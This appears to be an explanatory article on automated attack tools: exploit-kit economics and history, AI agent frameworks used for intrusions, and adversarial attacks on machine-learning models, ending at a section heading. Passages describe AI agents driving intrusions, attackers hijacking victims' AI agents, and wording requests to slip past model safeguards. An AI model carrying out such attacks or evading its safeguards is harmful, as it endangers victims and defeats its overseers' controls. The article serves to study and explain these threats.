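# Automated Attack Tools and Exploit Kits for Non-Experts

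## What it means to automate an attack and package it

Automated attack tools are programs that carry out steps of a computer attack that a person would otherwise do by hand. They range from simple tools that do one small job, such as checking a list of machines for a known flaw, to elaborate ones that take a user with little technical knowledge through nearly the whole attack. Criminals have sold and rented such tools to one another for at least two decades, and security staff lawfully use many similar ones to test their own networks. The browser exploit kits of the 2000s were an early commercial form. In the newest form, a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, chooses the steps. The best known, ARTEX, has become a byword for the whole class, as ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) reported.

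The tools matter because they let people carry out attacks they lack the skill to perform on their own. People disagree about how far this is true, and for whom, partly because they use a few terms loosely.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and intrusions

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Examples include a programming mistake that makes a web server send private files to strangers, and a database left on the open internet with its factory password. NIST, the US standards agency, lists more than a dozen definitions in its glossary entry *vulnerability*. Many are broader and include weaknesses in an organisation's procedures, such as a help desk that resets passwords for anyone who phones. The narrower sense is more useful here because a program can look for the same software flaw on thousands of machines.

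An exploit is code, or a sequence of steps, that uses a vulnerability. A flaw can exist in a program for years and do no harm until somebody works out how to use it. Writing an exploit may take an expert weeks, while running one that somebody else wrote may take a minute, and tools for non-experts depend on that difference. NICCS's *Explore Terms*, a US government glossary, defines an exploit more loosely as any technique for breaching the security of a system, which would include guessing a password.

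Attackers can often do without zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that have no fix when attackers begin to use them. Zeltser notes in *What is an Exploit Kit?* that many of the exploits in criminal kits target vulnerabilities that the software's maker has already patched. These exploits still work because people install patches late.

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system or network, together with whatever the attacker does there. NIST's entry *intrusion* also includes attempts to get in. Counts that include attempts will be far higher than counts of entries alone, because strangers' programs probe almost every machine on the public internet.

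### The stages of an intrusion

In *An Overview of Electronic Attacks*, Chen and Davis reduce most attacks to three stages, which are reconnaissance, gaining access and cover-up. Five stages are more helpful for judging tools. Suppose the victim is a dental supplier with forty employees.

The attacker begins by finding targets. Either the attacker has picked the supplier and wants to know what software it runs, or has picked a vulnerability and wants to know who has it. In the second case, the supplier is one address on a long list. Attackers automated this stage early. The CERT Coordination Center's *Overview of Attack Trends* begins its account of automated attacks with scanning for potential victims, and dates widespread scanning to 1997.

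The attacker then gets in by running an exploit against, say, the device that remote employees connect through, using a stolen password, or tricking somebody into opening a file. At first, this usually gives the attacker control of only one machine or account.

That account probably cannot do much, because operating systems limit what each user may do. A receptionist, for example, can open the order book but cannot switch off the antivirus software. Gaining privileges means obtaining an administrator's rights, through another vulnerability or a carelessly stored password.

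The attacker then moves through the network from the first machine to those that hold something of value, such as the file server or the backups. Every network is laid out differently, so the attacker has to work out what each machine does and which accounts can access it. This stage seems to require the most judgement of the five, and a fixed list of instructions is poorly suited to it.

Last, the attacker takes data, a step called exfiltration. Some attackers also encrypt the victim's files and demand payment to restore them. Others take nothing and leave themselves a way back in.

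Real attackers skip stages, repeat them and run them in parallel, and they can hide their tracks throughout. Some attacks also have no chosen victim. Chen and Davis point to viruses, worms and spam, whose senders want as many machines as they can get. Still, the stages are useful for questioning any claim that a tool "automates hacking". A tool that only gets a novice into the first machine leaves the novice in an unfamiliar network with the harder part still to do. The work before entry can also be long. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimate that a sophisticated operation against a well-defended target takes months to prepare.

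### Two meanings of "adversarial attack"

In machine learning, an "adversarial attack" is an input or training example that someone makes to cause a model to err or misbehave. The textbook case is a photograph altered too slightly for a person to notice, which an image classifier confidently mislabels. A doctored training example does its damage earlier, when the model learns from it. The attacker doesn't have to break into a computer in either case, only to supply something that the model will take in.

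The sections below cover both kinds of attack, since people have automated and packaged both. But findings about one are a poor guide to the other, because a program that fools image classifiers doesn't, for example, give its user access to a payroll server.

Attacks on AI systems and attacks that use them sometimes overlap. Companies that provide language models try to prevent harmful use with safeguards, namely training, filters and account checks. A person who words a request to get past those safeguards is attacking the model, and may be doing so to get help with an intrusion. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also cite a September 2025 case in which attackers hijacked their targets' AI agents and used them to manage the theft of data.

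### Automation and packaging

Automation means that the machine does a step, while packaging means that a person can run the tool without understanding that step. The two usually come together, but each can occur alone. A worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, is about as automated as an attack can be, but it offers a novice nothing because it has no user once its author releases it. A ready-made fake login page with instructions is packaged but has little automation, so anyone can use it but they do most of the work by hand.

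The security writer Bruce Schneier drew a similar distinction in the book *Secrets and Lies*. As Udell (2000) summarises it in *Bruce Schneier's Secrets and Lies*, automation resembles a burglar who can quickly try every possible key in a lock. Schneier also worried about "technique propagation", in which one clever person finds a vulnerability, works out how to exploit it, and can easily pass the result to anyone who wants it. An attacker can also reach a connected computer from anywhere. Udell adds that the same conditions help defenders, because one person can find a fix and distribute it to everybody. Packaging is the extra work of making a technique usable by non-experts, since a technique can also spread as a dense technical note that only experts can follow. People were packaging attacks by 1994, when a teenager released AOHell, a Windows program that put a collection of tricks against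 the online service AOL behind a simple interface, with basic instructions.

A rough scale runs from the single script to the AI agent:

| Tool | What the user supplies | What the tool decides | What the user still has to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single script | A target and the right settings | Very little; it follows the steps its author wrote | Which flaw the script concerns, and what to do with the result |
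| Exploit kit with a control panel | Money, victims' web traffic, and the malicious program to install | Which exploit to run against each visitor | How to run a campaign, but not how the exploits work |
| AI agent in a harness | A goal, or just a target | The next step, in the light of the last result | Disputed; perhaps very little |

An exploit kit is a packaged tool, sold or rented, that selects and runs exploits for a user who need not understand them. Zeltser notes that professionals disagree on the exact definition, but describes a kit as attacking web browsers and the programs that websites can open through them, with a web interface where the customer can track infections. Developers compete on how often they update their exploits and how easy the kit is to set up, and commercial kits come with customer service. Exploit kits are one branch of cybercrime-as-a-service, the sale or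 rental of tools, access and support so that buyers need not build their own.

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and choose the next step. The model only produces text. Software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions, returns the results, and gives the model its tools, memory and plan of work. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike, speaking to ABC News, compared the model to a car's engine and the harness to the chassis, body and wheels. The same model can therefore be harmless in one product and dangerous in another, depending on the harness. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's supervision, the person who builds the harness also controls the model.

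An agentic offensive framework is a harness that directs agents through the stages of an intrusion. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, uses the term in its alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). (The alert also refers to "super intelligence (SI) agents", which appears to mean AI agents in the sense just given.) Such a framework is very different from a chatbot that answers questions about hacking, because a person who gets an answer still has to act on it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the more advanced attackers had begun to move from basic prompting to agentic workflows.

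Meyers told ABC News that with these frameworks, "You basically put in the target." Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian joked in the same article that a grandmother without a laptop could manage it. Both work for companies that sell protection, and neither described a trial with beginners, so the last cell of the table remains unresolved for now.

Agents also differ from older tools in how they fail. Worms and botnets (networks of hijacked computers under one controller) follow the same steps on every machine. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that this allows a single patch, or one shared signature that defensive software uses to recognise the attack, to stop all of them at once. An agent that adapts at each step would not have that weakness. CISA, however, finds that the frameworks leave attackers' techniques and the vulnerabilities they target unchanged, while raising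 the speed of attacks, the number of organisations targeted and the variety of paths that attackers try. Both accounts can be true if agents mostly recombine familiar techniques in new orders, which seems the most likely reading. CISA's account carries more weight because it describes incidents the agency had responded to, while much of what Mittelsteadt and colleagues write about adaptive agents is expectation.

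### Skill and ability

Schneier (2026) argues in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that skill and ability were the same thing for most of human history, until computers separated them. Skill is what a person knows how to do, while ability is what they can get done with the tools available. His example of skill is the hacker group L0pht. In 1998, seven of its members told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in thirty minutes. Schneier thinks this was partly bravado, but whatever they could do came from understanding the systems. "Script kiddies", an old term of contempt for people who run attack tools written by others with little idea of how they work, had ability without skill. As these tools spread, the number of potential attackers rose. Schneier argues that AI widens the same gap much faster.

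Researchers call the measurable part of the gap "uplift", meaning how much better people perform a task with a tool than without it. A large uplift for beginners may not necessarily make them as good as experts, because experts can use the tool too. Schneier acknowledges that today's AI systems all work better when skilled people use them.

Schneier also points out that any doctor knows how to poison someone and any bridge engineer knows where to put the explosives, yet murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare. He attributes this to their long training, which gives them a moral code along with the skills. Someone who gets the ability from a tool has skipped that training, often belongs to no professional community, and has not absorbed a profession's norms.

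This argument relies on an analogy that fits hacking imperfectly, and it offers no figures. Winter, a commenter on Schneier's essay, suggested that long training may work by deterring people and weeding them out, since qualifying takes years and teachers tend to fail students who seem dangerous. That would explain the rarity of murderous doctors just as well, and a tool that needs no training would remove the barrier under either explanation. A more serious problem is that hacking has never had an equivalent of medical school. Plenty of people acquired the skill without the norms, and some of them built the kits. Zeltser says the developers often belong to criminal organisations motivated by money. The point about norms therefore probably applies to only some skilled hackers at most. The argument still supports the plainer claim that tools add possible attackers whom no profession has had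 a chance to shape.

Another reader of the essay thought the size of the pool of attackers does not matter, since a defence that keeps out one script kiddie keeps out all of them. That is nearly right when the attackers all run the same script, at least for organisations that have the defence in place. The argument is less reassuring if each attacker has an agent that tries a different path when the usual one fails.

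### Five kinds of evidence

Claims about these tools rest on evidence of five kinds, which answer different questions.

- Theory, mostly economic reasoning about costs, can show why someone would buy a tool instead of building it and what ought to happen as tools get cheaper. It cannot show that it has happened.
- A laboratory test can show what a tool, or a person using it, achieves under known conditions. Those conditions may be easy ones: Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that when AI models completed simulated intrusions for the UK AI Security Institute, the networks were small and weakly defended.
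- A forum study, in which researchers read what criminals write to one another, can show what people offer, want and complain about, though it rarely reveals whether their attacks worked.
- A case report can show that something has happened at least once, outside a laboratory. It is weak on frequency. CISA, for instance, reports "numerous incidents" and gives no number.
- An internet-wide count, of scans or victims or exploited vulnerabilities, can show whether attacks are becoming more common, but seldom who carried them out or how much they knew.

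## Why attack tools are sold ready-made: cost theory and the browser exploit kits

An attacker who wants money can build a tool, or can buy or rent one that somebody else has built. Which is better depends on the profit, and a short formula is enough to see how:

profit = n(pV − c) − F

Here n is the number of targets, p is the chance that an attack on one of them succeeds, V is the value of a success, c is the cost of attacking one target, and F is the fixed cost of the tool. The attacker pays F once, regardless of the number of targets. A target is worth attacking only if pV, the average takings per attack, is greater than c. The campaign is profitable only if the surpluses from all the targets add up to more than F.

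### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. One attacker spends $50,000 of programming time on a tool and $50 of labour on each target, and succeeds against one target in a hundred. A second rents a kit for $2,000 and has the same labour cost and success rate. A third pays $2,000 to set up an AI agent that costs $2 per target to run but succeeds half as often. The last three columns of the table show each attacker's profit or loss against three groups of targets.

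| Tool | F | c | p | 2,000 mid-sized firms (V = $10,000) | 100 mid-sized firms (V = $10,000) | 2,000 small shops (V = $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-built tool | $50,000 | $50 | 1% | +$50,000 | −$45,000 | −$130,000 |
| Rented kit | $2,000 | $50 | 1% | +$98,000 | +$3,000 | −$82,000 |
| AI agent | $2,000 | $2 | 0.5% | +$94,000 | +$2,800 | +$4,000 |

Renting makes the biggest difference to the attacker with only 100 targets, who could never recover $50,000. The seller now bears the cost of writing the tool and spreads it over many customers. A hundred renters at $2,000 each would bring in $200,000.

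A cheaper kit doesn't help an attacker who targets shops. Each attack costs $50 and brings in $10 on average, so the attacker would lose money even if the kit were free. Only a lower cost per attack, c, would help. With 2,000 targets, the rented kit breaks even when a success is worth $5,100, while the agent breaks even at $600, despite its lower success rate.

The agent can expect ten successes among the shops, worth $10,000 in all, against $6,000 of costs. However, that $4,000 profit disappears if somebody has to spend $400 worth of time on each victim, say to negotiate a payment.

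### Why most weak targets escape

Most people ignore most security advice, yet most come to no harm in a given year. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explain this by pointing out that an attacker who targets the general public has to make a profit on average. Some victims would be easy and lucrative, but that does not help an attacker who cannot tell in advance who they are.

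In their model, the attacker adds up the expected gain from every user attacked, multiplies it by the chance that a bank or other service fails to stop the fraud, and subtracts the cost of reaching all those users. Their best example is the person who uses a dog's name as a banking password. Suppose 1% of users do this, and a program can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. An attacker then gets into one account for every million people attacked. The millions of users who chose other passwords protect the careless dog owner, because including them makes the attack unprofitable.

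Florêncio and Herley also point out that if an attack works on the same people every time, every attacker who uses it ends up in the same accounts and has to share the money. This matters a great deal for packaged tools, because their customers all run the same exploits. In the example above, suppose one rival rents the same kit, gets into the same mid-sized firms and takes half the money. V falls to $5,000, the average takings per attack fall to $50, and the renter's $98,000 profit becomes a $2,000 loss. Such collisions may be common. Florêncio and Herley cite a study in which 71.8% of the computers infected with one piece of malware had at least one other infection. Zeltser's *What is an Exploit Kit?* describes criminals removing a competitor's malware from a machine they have just taken over.

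In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) separates attacks that scale from attacks that don't. An attack scales if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost, as with spam. Attacks that need effort for each victim don't scale, and Herley thinks most types of attack are like this.

An attacker who cannot scale has to choose targets well, which is hard. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attack in twenty must pay, the attacker needs a visible sign that is 500 times more common among worthwhile targets than among everyone else. For comparison, Herley gives figures for mammograms under which a positive result is about 14.5 times more common among women with cancer than among women without it, even after decades of work and millions of examples. Choosing targets is harder still when wealth is concentrated. According to *The Plight of the Targeted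 Attacker in a World of Scale*, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so an attacker who needs above-average takings does best to ignore nearly everybody.

After breaking in, thieves also have to get the money out. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they find them, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and pass it on in a form the bank cannot recall. Each mule can be used only once or twice. Herley therefore argues that the supply of mules limits bank password theft more than the supply of stolen passwords does.

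All of this assumes that the attacker wants to make money. Florêncio and Herley state this assumption explicitly, and leave out attackers who are motivated by curiosity, revenge, or fame, or who want one particular victim. That is a serious gap in a theory of non-expert attackers, since a bored teenager may be happy to lose money on a hobby. The theory is better at explaining what people will sell than what every buyer will do.

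### Why old exploits stay in use

If exploits take a lot of effort to write, an attacker who has one that works should be slow to replace it. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) modeled this idea in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* and tested it on a large body of data. In their model, the attacker avoids work and switches to a new exploit only when the old one stops being profitable, whereas the usual assumption in security is that an attacker will eventually exploit every vulnerability.

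The model begins with N machines. A share θ of them have a vulnerability that the attacker can already exploit, and their owners install patches at a rate λ. After a time t, the number of machines still open to attack is

Nθe^(−λt)

so the old exploit brings in less and less. A new exploit costs a large sum C at the start and earns extra money only from machines that the old one couldn't reach. The attacker has to choose the best moment to pay C. The wait is longer when C is large compared with the revenue from each machine, and shorter when the new exploit opens up many more machines.

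The model predicts that an attacker will have only one exploit for each version of a program, because a second one would open the same machines. It also predicts that attackers will prefer vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit reliably, and that they will be slow, waiting at least 100 to 400 days at the discount rates economists commonly use. If C is zero, the model reduces to the usual one, in which the attacker may use any vulnerability at any time.

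The data came from the security company Symantec and covered more than a million computers whose owners had agreed to share their records, with up to three years of attacks for each. Allodi and colleagues matched each recorded attack to the vulnerability it targeted, then looked at pairs of attacks on similar machines, which gave them about 2.3 million observations. Repeat attacks on the same vulnerability were the most common kind of pair for every type of software. The second attack became more likely to target a different vulnerability than the same one only after roughly 800 days. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit.

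The less common pairs followed the predicted order for browser plug-ins, but the result for servers was unclear. Internet Explorer was an apparent exception, because attackers had used two exploits against the same version, but it fits the theory rather well. Nearly all of these cases came from a single pair of vulnerabilities, and the second exploit was a light rearrangement of the first that took almost no effort to make.

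There is good evidence that old exploits stay in use, but weaker evidence that this is because attackers avoid work. The regression explained only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked, and no attack in the data could be linked to a person. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern could also arise if only a few people were able to write exploits, or if attackers had trouble finding suppliers. They doubt the first explanation because many sellers compete in the underground markets.

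Some of the reuse may also be left over from old attacks, rather than a result of attackers choosing to save effort. The data include attacks on the vulnerabilities that the Sasser and Conficker worms used, and an abandoned worm keeps sending the same exploit for years.

Attackers can also move quickly when someone else has done part of the work. Ransbotham and Mitra studied more than 400 million alerts from the intrusion detection systems of over 900 firms in 2006 and 2007. When whoever found a vulnerability disclosed it publicly at once, attacks spread through the firms about 12 days sooner than otherwise. Attacks also came sooner and reached more firms when a defensive signature for the attack was publicly available. The researchers suspect that attackers used the signatures to help build tools. These findings fit the work-averse model if published details lower C, but the study measured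 attack attempts, not attackers' costs.

### The argument that AI makes neglected targets pay

Recent writers have used the same economics to ask what happens when AI lowers the costs. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, focus on what they call trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, spend little on security and are slow to patch. Attackers have so far left many of these organisations alone, which Murphy and Stone attribute to the risk of arrest and to a shortage of skilled attackers, who had better uses for their time.

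They expect AI to change this in several ways. An attacker who hands the work to an AI system no longer has to supervise each attack, which lowers c. People without training can carry out attacks, so there are more attackers. AI may also remove clues that investigators rely on, such as reused code or an attacker's working hours. A lower risk of punishment would in effect lower c further.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) puts more weight on the fixed cost. Writing an exploit takes about as much work for a program with a hundred users as for one with a hundred million, so attackers have concentrated on popular software. If an agent can find and exploit vulnerabilities cheaply, obscure programs become worth attacking too, even with a low success rate, because each attempt costs almost nothing.

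The argument is sound, and the last column of the example table illustrates it on a small scale, but both papers reason mainly from expected capabilities, and neither measures what an attacker actually spends or earns. How far c falls depends on how much work people still have to do. Herley's point about money mules applies here, because an agent that breaks into a thousand shops has not yet turned any of them into cash. Zhuo and colleagues argue that the agent could read each victim's files, work out what is valuable there and tailor the attack. That would raise V for small victims, whose files have never been worth a person's time to search, but it would not recruit money mules.

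Competition may also hold attackers back, since cheap tools draw more of them to the same victims, but this effect may be weaker for agents than for kits. Florêncio and Herley show that when each attacker succeeds or fails independently, sharing victims becomes a problem only once the success probability p exceeds one divided by the number of attackers. At the agent's 0.5% in the example, that would take more than 200 attackers. Renters of the same kit get in each other's way much sooner because their exploits work on the same machines. The same may be true of agents built on the same model, but neither paper examines this.

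CISA found that agentic frameworks increase the number of organisations targeted, as a fall in c should. The finding does not show whether the new targets are small or neglected. The theory seems to predict the direction of the effect correctly, but the size of the effect is unknown. Whether criminals adopt a cheaper tool is a separate question, addressed by innovation theory and studies of criminal forums.

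### How the browser exploit kits worked

Browser exploit kits offer a better test because they have already risen and declined. *Kizzle*, by Stock, Livshits and Zorn, quotes a Microsoft report that dates commercial kits to at least 2006, when MPack, one of the best known early kits, appeared. Early kits took considerable technical expertise to use. According to the same report, this changed in 2010 with Blackhole, whose design suited novices. Angler followed a few years later and was among the leading kits until 2016.

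A kit sat on a web server and acted when someone visited its page. *EKHUNTER*, a study of 30 kits that Eshete, Alhuzali and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2015, describes the usual sequence. First, somebody had to bring the victim to the page through a link in spam, a misleading search result or a legitimate website that criminals had hacked. The page then collected details that browsers commonly give away, such as the browser's type and version, the operating system, the visitor's rough location and the installed plug-ins. Plug-ins were add-on programs, such as Adobe Flash and Java, that let a browser play video or run small applications.

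The kit compared these details with its list of exploits. If it had an exploit for the visitor's outdated version of Java, for example, it used that one. A successful exploit made the computer download and run whatever malware the kit's customer had chosen, usually without the victim noticing. The kit then recorded the infection in a database, along with the victim's browser, operating system and country. Visitors whom the kit failed to infect saw a harmless page.

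The matching step made the kits usable by non-experts, since someone with a single exploit has to know which machines it works on. A kit didn't need many exploits to do this. Stock and colleagues report that five to seven vulnerabilities per kit was fairly typical.

### Prices and the division of work

Blackhole cost about $1,500 a year, according to Eshete and colleagues, with free updates and cheaper licences for three or six months. The makers of another kit, Eleonore, charged extra for use on more than one web domain. Other sellers offered related services separately. One charged $150 a month to help customers' malware get past antivirus programs, which came to more over a year than a Blackhole licence.

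Herley puts the going rate for infected computers in developed countries at about $100 to $180 per thousand, or 10 to 18 cents each. At that price, a Blackhole customer who only sold the machines had to infect between about 8,300 and 15,000 of them to pay for a year's licence. Popular websites have far more visitors than that.

Customers probably spent more on visitors than on the kit. If one visitor in ten became infected, a rate assumed only for this calculation, each visit was worth between 1 and 1.8 cents to a customer who sold the infected machines. Anyone who paid more than that for traffic would lose money however cheap the kit was. Customers who had a more profitable use for the machines, such as extortion, could afford to pay more.

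Several groups made money from the same infection. Developers wrote and updated the kit. Traffic suppliers hacked websites or sent spam to bring in visitors. Some customers rented a kit to spread their own malware, while others ran one as a service and charged for each machine they infected with someone else's malware. *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) calls this arrangement "exploit-as-a-service", in which the attacker pays for a kit or a service to do the "dirty work" of exploiting the browser.

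Their measurements suggest that a few suppliers served many customers. Co-author Rossow's summary, *Paper on Exploit-as-a-Service at CCS 2012*, reports that the team found 32 families of malware that spread through drive-by downloads, which can infect people who simply visit a web page. Only a handful of kits supported them. Blackhole accounted for 29% of the malicious web addresses in the data, followed by Incognito. The formula predicts this concentration when F is large and a seller can spread it over many buyers. However, the 29% is a share of addresses, and one heavily visited address can infect more people than a hundred rarely visited ones. The researchers also used records of web address requests from real networks to estimate which malware reached the most people.

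The kits were not especially well made. Eshete and colleagues collected the code of their 30 kits from security researchers' mailing lists over two years and searched it for vulnerabilities. They found more than 180 in 16 of the kits, and automatically generated working exploits against six. Blackhole had 11,800 lines of code, and the average kit had about 3,200. Customers seem to have paid for results and convenience, and to have had little means of judging the quality of the code. The sample probably leaves out the best-guarded kits, though, because it includes only kits whose code had reached researchers.

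### Did the kits reuse old exploits?

Stock and colleagues listed the vulnerabilities that four prominent exploit kits targeted in September 2014. All four targeted the same Internet Explorer vulnerability from 2013, and one, Nuclear, still targeted an Adobe Reader vulnerability from 2010.

They also followed Nuclear for three months that summer. Its developers changed the outer layer of code, which disguised the kit from antivirus programs, 13 times. They added an exploit for only one vulnerability, from 2013, and removed none. Changing the disguise took minutes, while a new exploit was expensive unless the developers could copy it from a competitor, which they often did. They even took code for detecting antivirus software from a rival kit, RIG.

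This fits the work-averse model well, but the sellers did not always behave like the model's attackers. They competed on fresh exploits, so a seller who waited 400 days might have had no customers left. Trend Micro's *Exploits as a Service* (2016) lists vulnerabilities newly added to kits, including three in Flash and one in Microsoft's Silverlight that were catalogued that same year. Krebs on Security's *Crimeware Author Funds Exploit Buying Spree* (2013) reported that Blackhole's author had begun to buy custom exploits for a second, much more expensive kit that few people could get. That kit appeared to be behind a wave of online extortion in which each victim was worth far more than 18 cents.

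The model therefore describes the renters better than the sellers. Renters could put in as little effort as they liked, because their licence fee paid someone else to keep the kit up to date.

### Why the kits declined

By the end of 2016, the trade was much smaller. People usually attribute this to some mix of automatic browser updates, the disappearance of plug-ins, and the arrests of important people. The first two lower p in the formula, because fewer visitors have a vulnerability that the kit can use. An arrest removes a supplier and makes the others more nervous.

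Blackhole was the leading exploit kit when Russian police arrested its author, known as Paunch, in October 2013. A Russian court sentenced him to seven years in 2016. Without him, Blackhole soon stopped getting new exploits and its customers left. The rest of the market stayed more or less intact, so they could move to other kits. Less than a year later, Stock and colleagues could choose four others to study: Angler, RIG, Nuclear and Sweet Orange.

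Nuclear became inactive in spring 2016, and Angler vanished that June, shortly after Russian police arrested about fifty people over banking malware called Lurk. Security researchers later connected the Lurk group to Angler. This time no successor grew to the same size, although RIG and a few others remained in use for years, mainly against people who still used old versions of Internet Explorer.

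The best available clue to why the trade declined is the difference between 2013 and 2016. The trade survived Paunch's arrest in 2013 even though Blackhole was the largest kit, which suggests that arrests alone could not bring it down. By 2016, replacing a missing supplier had become less attractive, most likely because fewer visitors could be infected.

Vulnerable visitors had previously been plentiful. Florêncio and Herley cite a 2009 report that 80% of users had an unpatched version of Flash. They add that 22% of Internet Explorer users were still on version 6 in September 2010, years after its successor came out. Google's Chrome had installed updates silently since 2008, and Firefox began to do the same in 2012. As people moved to these browsers, old and unpatched versions became rarer.

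Plug-ins had given the kits a way around this. Every exploit in the September 2014 list targeted Internet Explorer or one of four add-ons (Flash, Java, Silverlight and Adobe Reader), and none targeted Chrome or Firefox directly. Someone with a fully updated browser could still be attacked through an old copy of Java. This route closed gradually. Chrome stopped supporting the Java plug-in in 2015, and Oracle, which makes Java, announced in January 2016 that it would retire the plug-in. Chrome began blocking Flash by default on most sites at the end of 2016, but Adobe didn't end support for it until December 2020.

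Flash's end therefore came far too late to explain the kits' collapse in 2016, but it can explain why they never recovered. Trend Micro called Flash the software that kits targeted most often, with more than a billion installations, so each new restriction on it removed a large share of the kits' possible victims.

Exploit kits probably declined mainly because fewer visitors were vulnerable, while arrests determined when particular kits disappeared. Plug-ins seem to have mattered somewhat more than updates to the browsers themselves, because most of the exploits on the 2014 list needed a plug-in. This ranking is tentative because the main changes overlapped in time and the effects of updates and plug-ins are hard to separate. Chrome, for example, had been updating its built-in copy of Flash since 2010. Criminals were also turning to email attachments in those years, which may have drawn customers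 away from the kits regardless of changes to browsers.

Yearly figures for the share of visitors infected, by browser and plug-in, would resolve much of this uncertainty. The kits' databases recorded each victim's browser and operating system, but researchers have seen little of that data.

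## Laboratory work on automating attacks on machine-learning models

While criminals were buying and then abandoning browser exploit kits, researchers were automating attacks on machine-learning models and releasing them in free toolboxes that a student can use. The attacks work well in laboratories. Some fool malware detectors, which ought to interest criminals, but there is little sign that criminals have adopted these attacks.

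### Finding the input by calculation

Spammers learned to fool classifiers by hand, disguising suspicious words or adding innocent ones. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, originally from 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues replaced this guesswork with a calculation. Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. Their method searched for the change that pushed the score furthest towards the wrong answer while keeping the input within a set distance of the original.

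Researchers now usually write the problem like this:

maximise L(x + δ, y), where no element of δ is larger than ε

Here x is the input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, y is its correct label, and δ is the list of changes. L is the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct label. The limit ε keeps the changes small enough for a person to overlook.

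Training a model means adjusting its parameters to reduce the loss, using the gradient, which measures how quickly the loss changes as each number changes. An attacker uses the gradient to adjust the input instead, so that the loss increases. Anyone with software for training models therefore already has most of what is needed to attack one.

A small example with made-up numbers shows how this works. A classifier takes a four-pixel image of a handwritten digit. It multiplies each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1, by a weight, adds the results and subtracts 0.5. It outputs "3" if the total is positive and "7" if it is negative. The attacker may change each pixel's brightness by at most 0.1.

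| Pixel | Original value | Weight | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | +2 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −1 | +0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | +3 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.7 | −2 | +0.1 | 0.8 |

The original image scores 1.2 − 0.4 + 1.5 − 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the classifier correctly labels it "3". In a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is the list of weights. The attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights, changing each by the full 0.1. The score falls by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.8, to −0.4, and the label changes to "7". The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−score)), rises from 0.51 to 0.91.

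A person might notice a change of 0.1, but real images have far more pixels. The digit images Biggio and colleagues used had 784. With weights of the same average size, changing each pixel by only 0.001 could move the score by about 1.6, because all the changes push it in the same direction.

The fast gradient sign method calculates the gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time, because a neural network's gradient changes with the input. If a step pushes the image past the limit on total change, the method brings it back within that limit.

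### When the attacker sees only the answers

These methods need the model's parameters to compute the gradient. Someone who sends files to a commercial malware detector sees at most its output, and so has to find a substitute for the gradient.

One option is to query the model repeatedly. If the four-pixel classifier reported its score, an attacker could submit the original image and four copies, each with one pixel slightly altered, and work out every weight from the five scores. An image with 784 pixels would take 785 queries. A neural network usually takes more because its gradient changes with the image, and a detector that answers only yes or no reveals much less per query.

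The other option is to train a substitute model. The attacker collects similar examples, gets the target to label them if possible, trains the substitute on them and attacks it using its gradients. The altered input may then fool the target too, which researchers call transfer. Biggio and colleagues tested attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files, both with full knowledge of the detector and with a substitute, and concluded that such detectors are easy to evade. They also warned that following the gradient can lead to inputs unlike anything in the training data, where the substitute predicts the target's behaviour poorly. To avoid this, they favoured inputs that resemble legitimate ones, which required more changes.

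### How expert work became a library call

For several years, defeating a new defence took a specialist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Some seemed strong only because they made the gradient useless to standard attacks, while the model remained vulnerable to small changes. The researchers developed three techniques to get around this and defeated seven of the nine.

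The standard attacks were already available as software. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) describes a free library with eleven attack methods. The user supplies a model and an input, and the library returns an altered input. Its developers wanted fair comparisons between defences. If each research group writes its own attack, a defence may score well because it is strong or because the attack is weak.

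*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a similar library from IBM that works with models from nine machine-learning packages and also includes defences. It is meant for researchers and for developers who want to secure their own models, so its users still need to know how to program.

Counterfit, which Microsoft released in 2021, came closer to a kit. It began as a set of scripts, each for attacking one model, and grew into a general tool that runs attacks from IBM's toolbox and other libraries. Its workflow resembles that of Metasploit, a popular tool for testing networks that comes with ready-made exploits. Users can accept the default settings or let the program choose random ones. Microsoft had found that 25 of the 28 organisations it surveyed lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems. MITRE (2023), a US non-profit research organisation, later announced a plug-in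 based on Counterfit for security staff without a deep background in machine learning.

These tools quickly become outdated when the models change. By 2024, Microsoft had found that Counterfit did not meet its needs for generative AI and had built a separate toolkit (Microsoft, 2024).

### AutoAttack and the end of hand-tuning

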